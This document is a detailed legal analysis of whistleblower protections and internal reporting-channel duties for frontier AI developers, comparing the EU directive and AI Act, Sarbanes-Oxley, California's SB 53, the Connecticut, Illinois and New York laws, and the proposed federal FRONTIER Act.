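The investigator should not be the person the report accuses, or anyone who depends on that person for a salary or promotion. The directive requires an "impartial person or department" but does not define impartiality. The same person or department may also receive the reports. A head of compliance who answers to the chief executive could investigate a junior manager impartially, but would have a conflict of interest if the report accused the chief executive.

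Sarbanes-Oxley deals with this problem better. The audit committee's members are independent directors, and the SEC's rule lets them hire their own lawyers and other advisers and requires the company to pay for them. The SEC thought this necessary partly because the committee might need outside help to investigate independently, and management could block an investigation by refusing to fund it.

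According to the Institute for Law & AI, a statute that requires a "reasonable" process without defining it might let the channel be run by the company's in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company and not to the reporter, or by an executive who might be accused in a report. Either choice could discourage people from reporting. A statute could prevent this by barring certain people from handling a report: anyone named in it, anyone who works for that person, and perhaps anyone whose bonus depends on the product launch.

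An independent investigator may still do very little. Three years after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, Law Journal Newsletters' *What to Do When an Audit Committee Complaint Arrives* (2005) observed that neither the Act nor the rules under it addressed what an audit committee had to do with a complaint. The directive is only somewhat better. It requires "diligent" follow-up, and defines follow-up as action to assess whether the allegations are accurate and, where relevant, to address the breach. A court can apply that standard, but the directive does not require the investigator to interview the reporter, examine particular evidence or write down the conclusions.

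### Answering the reporter and informing the board

The directive gives a company three months to provide feedback, which means telling the reporter what action it has taken or plans to take, and why. A company can therefore meet the deadline by describing a plan, without having solved the problem. The directive sets no deadline for finishing the investigation. It also doesn't require the company to tell the reporter the final result, although public authorities must tell reporters theirs.

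Three months may also be too long for AI. A developer can test and release a model in less time, so a reporter could receive feedback within the deadline but after the danger had reached the public. SB 53 requires monthly updates to the reporter. A statute could also tie the deadline to an event, for example by requiring the company to answer a report about a model before releasing it.

Escalation to the board matters most when senior managers are the problem. The SEC reasoned that an audit committee depends on management for much of its information, and that management may lack the right incentives to report its own questionable practices. The directive does not require companies to tell their directors anything about the reports they receive, so the manager who dismissed a warning may also decide whether the board hears of it. SB 53 requires quarterly updates to the board. A statute could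 also specify what these updates must contain, since a director learns little from being told only that the company received four reports and closed them all.

Finally, the directive requires companies to record every report. If someone reports orally and the company writes up the conversation, it must let that person check, correct and sign the transcript or minutes. But the directive also limits how long companies may store reports, to protect the personal data of the people involved. Sarbanes-Oxley requires companies to retain complaints but doesn't set a retention period.

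For AI developers, the evidence a report mentions may be more important than the report. A company may routinely overwrite evaluation logs or delete old versions of a model. A statute could require it to preserve whatever a report refers to until the investigation ends. If the statute only required the company to act reasonably, the company could delete the logs on its usual schedule, and the reporter would have to argue later that it should have kept them.

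A reasonableness standard can adapt to companies and technologies that legislators did not foresee, and a court may still decide that a particular channel was too poor to meet it. But courts usually decide this after something has gone wrong, whereas a missed seven-day deadline is obvious right away. Legislators can combine the two approaches by setting minimum rules for independence, deadlines and records, and requiring the rest of the process to be reasonable.

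### How the AI Act adopts the EU's channel rules

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the Whistleblower Directive to "the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of the people who report them. It does not create a new channel. A company with 50 or more workers already has one and must handle reports of AI Act breaches under the same rules as other reports.

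Koivula and Koch's guide for AI workers, on a website that the Future of Life Institute runs, gives the example of an employee who reports that a powerful general-purpose model has inadequate cybersecurity. Inadequate cybersecurity would breach Article 55 of the Act, which applies to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The directive also covers breaches that are very likely to occur, so an engineer who learns that her company is about to release such a model without a legally required evaluation does not have to wait for the release to report it.

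Article 87 of the AI Act applies from 2 August 2026. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the European Commission warned that people who reported breaches of the Act before then would have the directive's protection against retaliation only if they showed that their report also concerned a field the directive already covered, such as product safety or data protection.

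The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, came into force on 27 July, just before that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* summarises the changes as later enforcement of key obligations, lighter requirements for certain businesses and additional prohibited practices. None of these alters the whistleblowing rule, so Article 87 still appears to apply from the same date.

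The Omnibus affects what people can report. It postponed the main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, until December 2027 or August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. Until then, failing to meet those duties is not an infringement. The delay makes little difference to frontier developers, whose main duties under the Act concern general-purpose models and have applied since August 2025. The Omnibus also adds to what people can report by prohibiting, from 2 December 2026, certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent.

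Some uncertainty remains about who can rely on Article 87 and for what:

- Koivula and Koch expect some member states to be slow in adding the AI Act to their whistleblower laws. A worker in such a country might have to persuade a court that the directive's protection applies anyway.
- They also consider it unclear whether the protection covers risks from a model that a company uses only internally. Frontier developers often use their newest models in-house before release, so this could exclude some of the most important reports.
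- The working relationship must be governed by EU law. A researcher in San Francisco with a Californian contract would normally have to rely on SB 53 instead.
- The threshold of 50 workers applies to each legal entity, so a developer with thousands of staff in California and 40 in a Dublin subsidiary may not owe a channel in Dublin.

### Why each duty depends on the other

Paul Somers told senior management at his employer, the property company Digital Realty Trust, that his supervisor had removed internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley, and the company dismissed him. He had not contacted the SEC. Seven months later he sued under the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act.

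Dodd-Frank offered him better terms than Sarbanes-Oxley. The ABA Journal reports that under Dodd-Frank, whistleblowers could go directly to federal court, had at least six years to do so, and could recover double back pay. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, he would have had to complain to a government agency within 180 days, a deadline he had missed by the time he sued, and could have recovered only his actual losses.

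Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. An SEC rule applied this definition only to financial awards for whistleblowers, not to protection from retaliation, and the lower courts sided with Somers. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). SCOTUSblog's *Whistling while you work is whistling in the wind* explains that the justices considered the definition clear, so the SEC could not reinterpret it.

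Somers and the federal government had warned the Court that its reading would hurt employees such as the lawyers and auditors who have to report problems internally under other rules. The Court replied that Dodd-Frank would protect them too, provided they told the SEC before the company retaliated. But an employee who is fired after raising a problem internally and before telling the SEC has no Dodd-Frank claim, even if she calls the SEC the next day.

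Internal reporters still had some protection after the decision, since Somers could have used Sarbanes-Oxley if he had filed a complaint in time. But an employee who reported only through the company's procedure had a weaker claim than one who went straight to the government. Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court, 9-0, Denies Bid to Expand Whistleblower Protections* (2018) suggested that the ruling could discourage employees from trying to resolve complaints internally. A company that wants to hear about problems first should therefore want the law to protect internal reports.

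The same gap can arise in an AI law if legislators draft the channel and the retaliation ban separately. SB 53 protects internal reports, but the Institute for Law & AI has found that an employee may use the channel if she honestly believes there is a danger, while the ban protects her only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly and have no claim under SB 53 if the company then punished her.

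The directive links the duty to set up a channel more closely to the ban on retaliation, because it protects a report through the internal channel on the same terms as a report to a public authority. If a worker shows that she made a report and then suffered a detriment, such as dismissal, the court presumes retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This is easier for the worker than California's test, under which she must first prove that her report contributed to the dismissal.

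A reporting channel also makes the ban on retaliation easier to enforce. A dated acknowledgement proves that the worker made a report and is strong evidence that her employer knew about it. A channel could also make the *failure to respond* wording in the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act easier to apply. If the law gave the company three months to answer and it did not, the employee could point to a definite date on which it had failed to respond.

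### The arguments for requiring a channel

Supporters of a duty to set up a reporting channel expect it to help companies correct problems early. The people who can stop a release or repair a safeguard work at the company, and they can act within hours if the right person hears about the problem. A state official would first have to understand the report and then find a legal power to intervene. Internal reporting also keeps dangerous or secret information inside the company. For example, a biosecurity researcher can attach the model's answers to an internal report when she might hesitate to send them anywhere else.

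This argument assumes the company wants to correct the problem. Managers who do not know that a team skipped a test will probably welcome the warning. If they ordered the team to skip it, they learn nothing from a report, and the channel can help only if it reaches someone above them.

Directors can dismiss a chief executive or delay a launch, but they see mainly what management shows them, so they need their own source of information. The SEC relied on this argument when it wrote its rule on audit committees. It is at least as strong for AI developers, whose directors may lack the technical knowledge to notice what a presentation leaves out. A reporting channel that leads to the board gives directors a second source and makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know about a problem.

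The records are evidence of what the company knew. If a model causes harm, investigators will want to know whether anyone had warned the developer, when, and what it did. They can learn much of this from a dated report and the company's reply. An honest company can also use these records to show that it took a warning seriously and had good reasons to reject it.

But because the records can provide such proof, companies have a reason to keep few details in them. A company might encourage employees to raise concerns in conversation, or have its lawyers conduct the investigation so that it can claim legal privilege over the findings. A statute should therefore require the company to record the report, its response and its reasons, not only that it closed the case.

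### The arguments against, and some replies

The most common criticism is that companies will buy a hotline, mention it in the staff handbook, and otherwise carry on as before. Lipman argued in *Improving the Flow of Information to the Audit Committee* that this happened under Sarbanes-Oxley. Most public companies set up hotlines, but these seldom led managers to bypass the chief executive or finance director and tell the audit committee what they knew. His evidence dates from around 2011, and later studies of hotlines give a more detailed picture, but the weakness he described is a natural result of a law that prescribes so little.

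Specific duties help because an inspector can check whether a company acknowledged each report within seven days and whether the board received its updates, but they still need a penalty behind them. The directive requires member states to punish companies that hinder reports, retaliate, bring vexatious lawsuits or reveal a reporter's identity, but it does not explicitly require a penalty for a company that never sets up a channel. Member states may add such a penalty, because the directive sets only minimum standards.

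A more serious objection is that an internal report warns the accused. A manager who learns of it can delete messages, agree on a story with colleagues, or build a case against the person he suspects of reporting him. Confidentiality rules protect the reporter's name, but the report's content may be enough to identify her. The directive also protects the accused's right to answer the allegations, so an investigator cannot keep them from him indefinitely.

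This risk is a good reason to have independent handlers who secure the evidence before they speak to the accused. It is a weaker argument against having a channel, because without one many employees would take the concern to their own manager, who might be the person responsible and would have no duty to keep it confidential. The risk is greatest if senior executives are involved, so employees should then be free to go directly to a public authority.

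Critics also worry that channels divert reports from regulators. An employee who reports internally may feel she has done her duty, or may wait months for an answer while the company prepares its defence. A company can discourage outside reports by presenting its own channel as the proper route and any other as disloyal. The directive requires member states to encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the person reporting sees no risk of retaliation.

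The best reply is to let the employee choose where to report. Under the directive, she may go to a public authority without reporting internally, and the company must give her clear information about how to do so. SB 53 likewise protects employees who report to the Attorney General without ever having used the internal channel. Ganz and Koch add that the two routes can support each other. They cite research showing that companies improve their internal policies when regulators take whistleblower protection seriously, presumably because they want to hear about problems before the regulator does.

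If an employee has reported only to her company and it misses the three-month deadline, Article 15 of the directive normally requires her to report to a public authority and give it time to act before she goes to the public. That usually takes up to three more months, or six in justified cases. Article 15 is therefore stricter than Koivula and Koch suggest when they describe the directive as protecting people who go to the public after reporting internally *or* externally without adequate action. The employee may go to the public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. A dangerous model release could qualify, but she would have to make that judgement herself, and a court might later disagree.

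## The laws written for frontier AI developers

The EU's directive applies to employers in every industry, while California, Connecticut and Illinois have written whistleblower rules only for frontier developers. All three state laws include a rule about retaliation and a duty to set up a reporting channel. New York regulates the same companies but appears to cover their whistleblowers only under its general employment law. Connecticut and Illinois took much of their wording from California's SB 53, so the three laws often differ only by a changed or missing phrase.

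In the table, *covered employees* are those whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents.

| | California: SB 53 | Connecticut: Public Act 26-15, section 2 | Illinois: Public Act 104-0538 | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation ban | Binds all frontier developers | Binds all frontier developers, but may forbid only rules and contracts that permit retaliation | Binds all frontier developers | None specific to AI; section 740 of the Labor Law binds employers generally |
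| Channel duty | Large frontier developers must accept anonymous reports from covered employees | Same | Same | None |
| Updates to the reporter | Monthly | "Reasonable" | Monthly | None |
| Reports to officers and directors | At least quarterly; the company need not share a report with an officer or director it accuses | At least quarterly; the company must not share a report with an officer or director it accuses | Same as California | None |
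| Notices to staff | A posted notice, or a yearly written one that covered employees acknowledge | Same | Same | A posted notice under section 740 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 October 2026; the channel by 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | Section 740 already applies |

### SB 1047 and what survived of it

California's legislature first tried to protect AI whistleblowers in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California Legislature analysis, the bill would have required developers of frontier models to create and carry out comprehensive safety and security protocols. Its whistleblower clauses would have helped the state find out whether developers complied. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions* explains that the bill would have forbidden developers and their contractors to stop employees from giving information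 to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or to retaliate against employees who did.

To be protected under SB 1047, an employee needed a "reasonable belief" that the company was breaking the bill's rules or that its model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An article in the National Law Review called this a notable step towards what the signatories of the 2024 open letter on the right to warn had wanted. The bill also required an anonymous internal reporting process with monthly updates, much like the one SB 53 now requires.

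SB 53 is narrower in two ways. It replaces "unreasonable risk" with a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and its ban on retaliation protects only covered employees. Early drafts also included contractors, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The newspaper also reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, later could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

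But SB 53 protects reports to more recipients. According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, SB 1047's ban covered disclosures to two state officials, so an employee who first told her manager would have had to rely on section 1102.5. SB 53's ban covers reports to federal authorities and some reports inside the company.

### How SB 53 bans retaliation

SB 53's whistleblower rules are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code. The ban on retaliation applies to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It protects a covered employee who reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a danger of the kind described above or that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules.

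The ban is strangely worded. In the text that AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) reproduces, a developer may not make, adopt, enforce or enter into a rule, policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure "or retaliates against a covered employee for disclosing" information. Read strictly, this forbids only a rule, policy or contract that retaliates. But companies usually retaliate through a manager's decision, which few would write into a policy. Section 1102.5 avoids the problem by covering gagging rules and retaliation in separate sentences.

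Other parts of section 1107.1 make it fairly clear that the act of retaliation is illegal too. The burden-of-proof clause refers to a "prohibited action against the covered employee", and another clause preserves the company's right to discipline an employee for conduct unrelated to her retaliation claim. The law also lets a court award attorney's fees to a successful plaintiff. These clauses would make little sense if a company could lawfully dismiss a whistleblower as long as it had no written policy of doing so.

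An employee can also petition the court for a temporary order before her case is over, for example to return to her job. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke section 1107.1. It must also consider the "chilling effect" on her colleagues, who may keep quiet if they see her lose her job. The order stays in force during an appeal. This could matter a lot to researchers, because a year away from the newest models can damage their careers. But the order protects only the employee, and section 1107.1 does not let her ask the court to delay the release of a dangerous model.

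Two details affect how far the ban extends:

- SB 53's transparency rules define catastrophic risk by reference to *frontier models*, but its whistleblower rules refer to *foundation models*, a wider category with no computing threshold. A covered employee at a frontier developer can therefore report a danger from one of its smaller models, even though the company owes no transparency report on that model.
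- SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade staff to discuss a project with state officials, the company could argue that the contract displaced an employee's right to tell the Attorney General. She might still have a protected route to a federal authority.

SB 53 adds to section 1102.5 without removing any of its protections, so employees outside the covered group keep their rights under it, including the right to report a breach of SB 53. Critics have focused on how narrow the new ban is, and Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that SB 53's rule against restrictive agreements also applies only to covered employees.

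The law also controls what the state does with the reports it receives. They are exempt from California's public records law, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety. From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also publish an annual summary, anonymised and aggregated, of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The first summary could give outsiders some idea of whether anyone is using the law, although a low number of reports could mean either that little is wrong or that employees are afraid to report.

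### How SB 53's reporting channel works

Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) presents the notices and the internal process as safeguards that let employees report without fear of retaliation. Every frontier developer must provide the notices. A company can post a permanent notice in each workplace, give new covered employees an equivalent notice and periodically send one to those who work remotely. Alternatively, it can send every covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure that each of them acknowledges it.

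A company has to decide which employees are covered before it can send these notices, and the notices could later serve as evidence of that decision. If a company notifies an evaluation engineer of her rights every year and then argues that her job was never covered, she can show the court her acknowledgements. A cautious company may instead notify all its technical staff, which would tell more people that the law exists.

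Under SB 53, only large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" for reports. The process must let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's transparency rules.

The company must then give the person who reported a monthly update on its investigation and its response. If the report was anonymous, the company cannot send these updates by e-mail, and a letterbox can only receive reports. A simple solution is a web portal where each reporter uses a case number and password to read the company's replies and answer its questions.

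Under California's SB 53, someone who reports a skipped biological weapons test on 2 March should get a first update from the company by about 2 April, while the EU directive allows three months for feedback. But the directive also requires an acknowledgement within seven days, and SB 53 does not. If a broken portal kept the California report from arriving, the person who sent it might wait a month before having any reason to suspect a problem.

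The monthly duty also lasts as long as the investigation, and SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing one. A company might send "we are still looking into this" every month until it has released the model. If true, this would probably satisfy the duty to report the investigation's status. A court could still decide that a process in which nothing ever happened was not reasonable, but the employee would first have to persuade someone to sue the company.

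At least once a quarter, the company must share the "disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. This wording suggests that directors should receive the reports themselves and the company's replies, not just a count of cases. The requirement is one of the stronger parts of SB 53, and the Whistleblower Directive has no equivalent. A manager at a covered company cannot lawfully keep a warning from the board for more than about three months, although a warning about a release planned for the following week could still reach the board too late.

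SB 53 makes an exception when a report alleges wrongdoing by an officer or director, because otherwise the company would have to hand the accusation to the accused. The exception is weaker than it looks:

- It only removes the *duty* to share the report with that person. It does not forbid the company to do so.
- It applies only if the employee has alleged wrongdoing by an officer or director. If she writes that "the company released the model without the test", the executive who approved the release may receive her report in the ordinary way. She may have to accuse him expressly to keep it from him.
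- The accused's allies on the board still receive the report.

If a subsidiary trains the models, SB 53 may require reports only to the subsidiary's officers and directors, who may be managers from the parent company. The law counts affiliates' revenue toward the threshold for a large developer, but it does not explicitly require reports to an affiliate's board.

### Whether Connecticut forbids retaliation or only policies that permit it

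The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is a 74-page law that also regulates companion chatbots and subscriptions to AI services. Its only rules for frontier developers are the whistleblower rules in section 2. Unlike California and Illinois, Connecticut does not require these developers to publish a safety framework or report incidents.

Covered employees have less to report in Connecticut than in California because Connecticut has no frontier transparency rules for a developer to break. The new protection and reporting channel cover only specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk. An engineer in California who learns that her company skipped a promised test can report a breach of its safety framework. In Connecticut, she would also have to believe that skipping the test had created such a danger, which she may have no way of knowing. The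 Connecticut law also does not define "frontier model", although its definition of catastrophic risk depends on the term, and its list of catastrophic incidents omits a model evading its developer's control.

The retaliation rule in subsection (b) has been in force since 1 October 2026. A frontier developer may not "make, adopt, enforce or enter into any rule, regulation, policy or contract" that would allow the company to punish an employee for activity that Connecticut's general whistleblower statute, section 31-51m, protects. The ban also covers any rule, regulation, policy or contract that would allow certain people at the company to discipline or retaliate against a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that the issue she reported indicates a catastrophic danger.

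A manager at a company with no written policy on whistleblowers might dismiss a researcher the day after she reports such a danger. On a literal reading, the company would not have broken subsection (b), because it has not adopted a rule that permits retaliation and her contract does not provide for it. The company would have broken the subsection if its staff handbook had permitted retaliation, but no competent lawyer would let it include such a rule.

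There are some good arguments against this reading:

- A "policy" need not be written. If several managers had punished people for reporting, or a senior executive had approved the dismissal, a court might infer an unwritten policy and find that the company had enforced it. This argument is weaker if one manager acted alone.
- Subsection (d) requires companies to notify covered employees of their "rights" under the section. A protection from retaliation that disappeared whenever the company kept its policy unwritten would hardly be a right.
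- Courts try not to read a statute so that it achieves nothing, and a ban on policies that almost no company has would achieve very little.

A standard at-will contract might itself breach subsection (b), because a clause that allows dismissal for any reason, taken literally, also allows dismissal for reporting a catastrophic danger. A company could answer that every such clause is subject to whistleblower law, or it could add an exception. This interpretation would give the subsection some practical effect, but the subsection would still apply to the contract and not the dismissal.

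California's clause has a similar grammatical flaw, but its rules on the burden of proof, injunctions and employees' lawsuits help a court read it as a ban on retaliation. Connecticut's section 2 has no rule on the burden of proof and gives employees no right to sue. It allows injunctions only in actions by the Attorney General, who could seek one against a policy as easily as against a dismissal. A court may well decide that the legislature meant to forbid retaliation, but workers should not have to depend on that. The legislature could remove the doubt by adding one sentence that forbids developers to retaliate.

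Connecticut's drafters also seem to have confused the people who may receive a report with those who might punish the employee for it. California lets an employee report to a person with authority over her or to a covered employee who can investigate the issue, while Connecticut lists these same people as those whom a policy may not allow to retaliate. Subsection (b) therefore doesn't list who may receive reports of catastrophic danger. This might help employees, since a report to anyone could be protected, but a court might instead decide that the legislature meant only internal reports.

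A business association objected to the new rules because it considered existing law sufficient. It was partly right. Section 31-51m already forbids Connecticut employers to punish workers who report suspected violations of law to a public body. A researcher who tells a state agency about an illegal act may have a better claim under that statute than under the new one. But section 31-51m does not protect someone who tells only her own company, or who reports a danger that breaks no law. Warnings about AI are often of this kind. Section 31-51m also does not require a reporting channel, so it could not replace that part of the bill.

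Connecticut's reporting channel duty is much clearer. By 1 January 2027, each large frontier developer must set up and maintain a reasonable process for covered employees to report anonymously. The company must provide "reasonable updates" on its investigation and response, whereas California requires monthly updates. Connecticut's standard may sometimes require more than California's, because a court could find that a reasonable company would answer an urgent warning within days. For an ordinary report it will probably require less, and the reporter can't be sure when an update is overdue. A developer subject to both laws will probably run one system and send monthly updates to everyone.

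Connecticut's law handles reports about senior people better than California's. If a covered employee accuses an officer or director, Connecticut forbids the company to share the report, or its updates on the report, with that person, while California only excuses the company from sharing them. Under Connecticut's law, an accused director could still learn of the report from a colleague.

### Illinois copies the channel but already had a broad retaliation ban

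The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a reporting channel. Section 20 repeats California's rule almost word for word, including anonymous reporting, monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, and the weaker form of the exception for the accused. The requirements for staff notices are also the same as California's.

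Section 20 bans retaliation for reports to the recipients on California's list and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the Act. Covered employees may also use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. The legislature copied California's awkward phrase about a rule or contract that "retaliates" but left out the clauses that clarify it.

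This matters less in Illinois, because the state's general Whistleblower Act directly forbids employers from taking "retaliatory action". It covers reports to government agencies, supervisors, principal officers and board members. The employee must believe in good faith that the company is breaking a state or federal law, or that its conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety.

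This older ban is broader than section 20 in almost every respect. It protects employees in any job. They need only a good-faith belief, whereas section 20 requires reasonable cause, and they do not have to show that the danger could become a catastrophe. An engineer in Chicago who believes that a medical chatbot could kill a dozen patients can use the Whistleblower Act, but section 20 would probably not help her.

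The new Act also adds section 15(e) to the Whistleblower Act. This section protects employees from retaliation if they disclose, or threaten to disclose, "any violation" of the AI Act in good faith. The older clauses already cover reports that a company has broken state law, including the AI Act, but only if the report goes to a listed recipient. Section 15(e) has no such list, so it might also protect an employee who tells a journalist or an independent expert that her company has broken the AI Act, which SB 53 does not explicitly do.

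The older clauses protect an employee who *believes* that her employer is breaking the law, whereas section 15(e) refers to disclosing a *violation*. If a court required an actual violation, section 15(e) would not protect an employee who went to the press with an honest but mistaken claim. An employee who reports to an agency or a supervisor avoids this risk because she can rely on the older clauses.

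Illinois therefore had less need than California for a new retaliation ban, and the main benefit of section 20 is the reporting channel. The section also forbids contracts and policies that stop covered employees from reporting. Its retaliation ban also covers reports to a colleague who has authority to investigate but is not a supervisor, such as a safety engineer on another team.

One weakness of the Act is its timing. The employee rules begin in January 2027, but large frontier developers do not have to publish and follow a safety framework until January 2028. During that first year, a company that departs from its framework does not break the framework duty in Illinois. An employee could still report other breaches, such as a false statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk or a failure to report a serious incident within 72 hours.

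The other weakness looks like a drafting mistake. The Act exempts from the state's freedom of information law "any covered employee report made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 contains only general language about how the Act relates to other laws. A court might correct an obvious error, or another exemption might apply, but for now an employee cannot be certain that her report to the state is exempt from public disclosure. The legislature should correct the reference before someone requests such a report.

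### New York leaves whistleblowers to its general law

New York's RAISE Act, even as amended, does not appear to ban retaliation or require developers to set up reporting channels. Employees of frontier developers in the state can instead rely on section 740 of the Labor Law, which applies in every industry. It protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

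For someone deterred mainly by fear of retaliation, New York's section 740 may be better than SB 53. A contractor who reports a serious danger to a supervisor may have a claim under it even if the danger is not catastrophic. The RAISE Act should make section 740 more useful because it gives employees new violations to report, such as a company hiding an incident that the Act requires it to disclose.

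Under section 740 of New York's Labor Law, an employee is normally expected to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer about a problem before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger. But the state does not require the company to have a procedure for hearing such reports, to let employees make them anonymously, to respond to them, or to pass them on to the board. A developer with offices in both New York and California may let its New York staff use the channel it built for California, but New York law does not oblige it to.

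### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

Congress could override much of this state legislation. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law, and Congress can also expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Lawyers call both *preemption*. Congress considered far broader preemption in 2025, when a budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

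The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft that had its own whistleblower rules, proposed a three-year preemption of state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In a document about the draft, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said it would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The office argued that standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers belong at the federal level, and said state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) observes that the draft itself did not distinguish federalizing the state laws from preempting them.

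Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety anyone had proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Whistleblowers would have been worse off if the federal protection was weaker than the state rules it replaced.

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced a narrower bill on 23 July 2026. It would require large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents to the Department of Commerce. The department could order a company to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

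The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains no whistleblower rules, neither a ban on retaliation nor a requirement for an internal reporting channel. Its sponsors described it as part of the broader framework of the Great American AI Act, according to Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). They may therefore intend to address whistleblowers in another bill.

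The bill would at least require the Department of Commerce to let any member of the public, including a developer's employee, report a "critical safety incident" confidentially. It defines such incidents more broadly than SB 53 does, and a loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was hurt. But the employer could still guess who had made the report, and the bill would give the employee no claim if the employer then dismissed her.

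Section 9 of the bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure of information about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, or incident reporting. The section does not mention whistleblowers, and its effect on SB 53's whistleblower rules may differ from rule to rule.

| Part of SB 53 | Likely effect of the FRONTIER Act |
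|---|---|
| Ban on retaliation for reporting a catastrophic danger | Probably survives, because the preempted areas concern disclosures by a *developer*, not by its employees |
| Ban on retaliation for reporting a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Survives on paper, but has little left to protect if federal law has preempted those rules |
| Monthly updates to the reporter | Probably survive, but a company could argue otherwise |
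| Quarterly reports to officers and directors | Probably survive, because the information stays inside the company |

A company arguing against the monthly updates would rely on the bill's definition of risk transparency, which includes disclosing to a state, a member of the public "or other person" the practices a developer uses to manage catastrophic risk. An update on how the company is responding to a dangerous model might fit that definition. The better reading is that Congress had public disclosure in mind and that an employee is not an outsider to her own company. Still, the argument could delay enforcement. Adding a line to the bill to preserve state whistleblower laws would prevent that delay.

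Losing the transparency rules could do more damage, because they made many safety concerns reportable as violations of law. SB 53 provides that it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. The rest of the law can remain in effect if some provisions do not, so losing the transparency rules would not also remove the whistleblower rules. But an employee who reported that her company had ignored its safety framework might no longer be reporting a violation of California law.

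She could eventually report a breach of federal law instead, because the FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to comply with their frameworks, and section 1102.5 protects reports of federal violations. But the federal framework duty could begin as late as a year after enactment, while section 9 has no delayed start. Unless Congress aligned the two dates, there could be a year when California could not enforce its framework duty and the federal one did not yet apply. An employee who reported a skipped test during that year would have to show that skipping it created a catastrophic danger or broke some other law.

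The word "new" makes this less certain. A state could argue that section 9 affects only obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, which would leave SB 53 intact. The bill's sponsors probably did not mean this, because section 9 also forbids states to *enforce* such laws, and enforcement normally concerns existing laws.

The bill expressly preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. This covers section 1102.5, Illinois's older whistleblower protections, Connecticut's section 31-51m and New York's section 740. Because New York relies on a general statute, employees there would keep their retaliation claims under this kind of preemption, but the bill could still preempt the RAISE Act duties whose violations they might report.

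As of 9 September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act's latest action as its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, alone or as part of another law.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that a company spokesperson told Reuters the draft reflected the "Advanced AI Framework" that Anthropic had published in June. The draft would require developers to test their models, publish the results and submit to independent evaluation. Only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

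Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft includes a whistleblower provision. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) lists a duty to "protect whistleblowers", and Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* refers to a duty to "maintain whistleblower protections". Neither describes the provision further. The phrases could refer to a ban on retaliation, a reporting channel or both, and a company might satisfy a loosely worded duty by adopting an internal policy that employees could not enforce.

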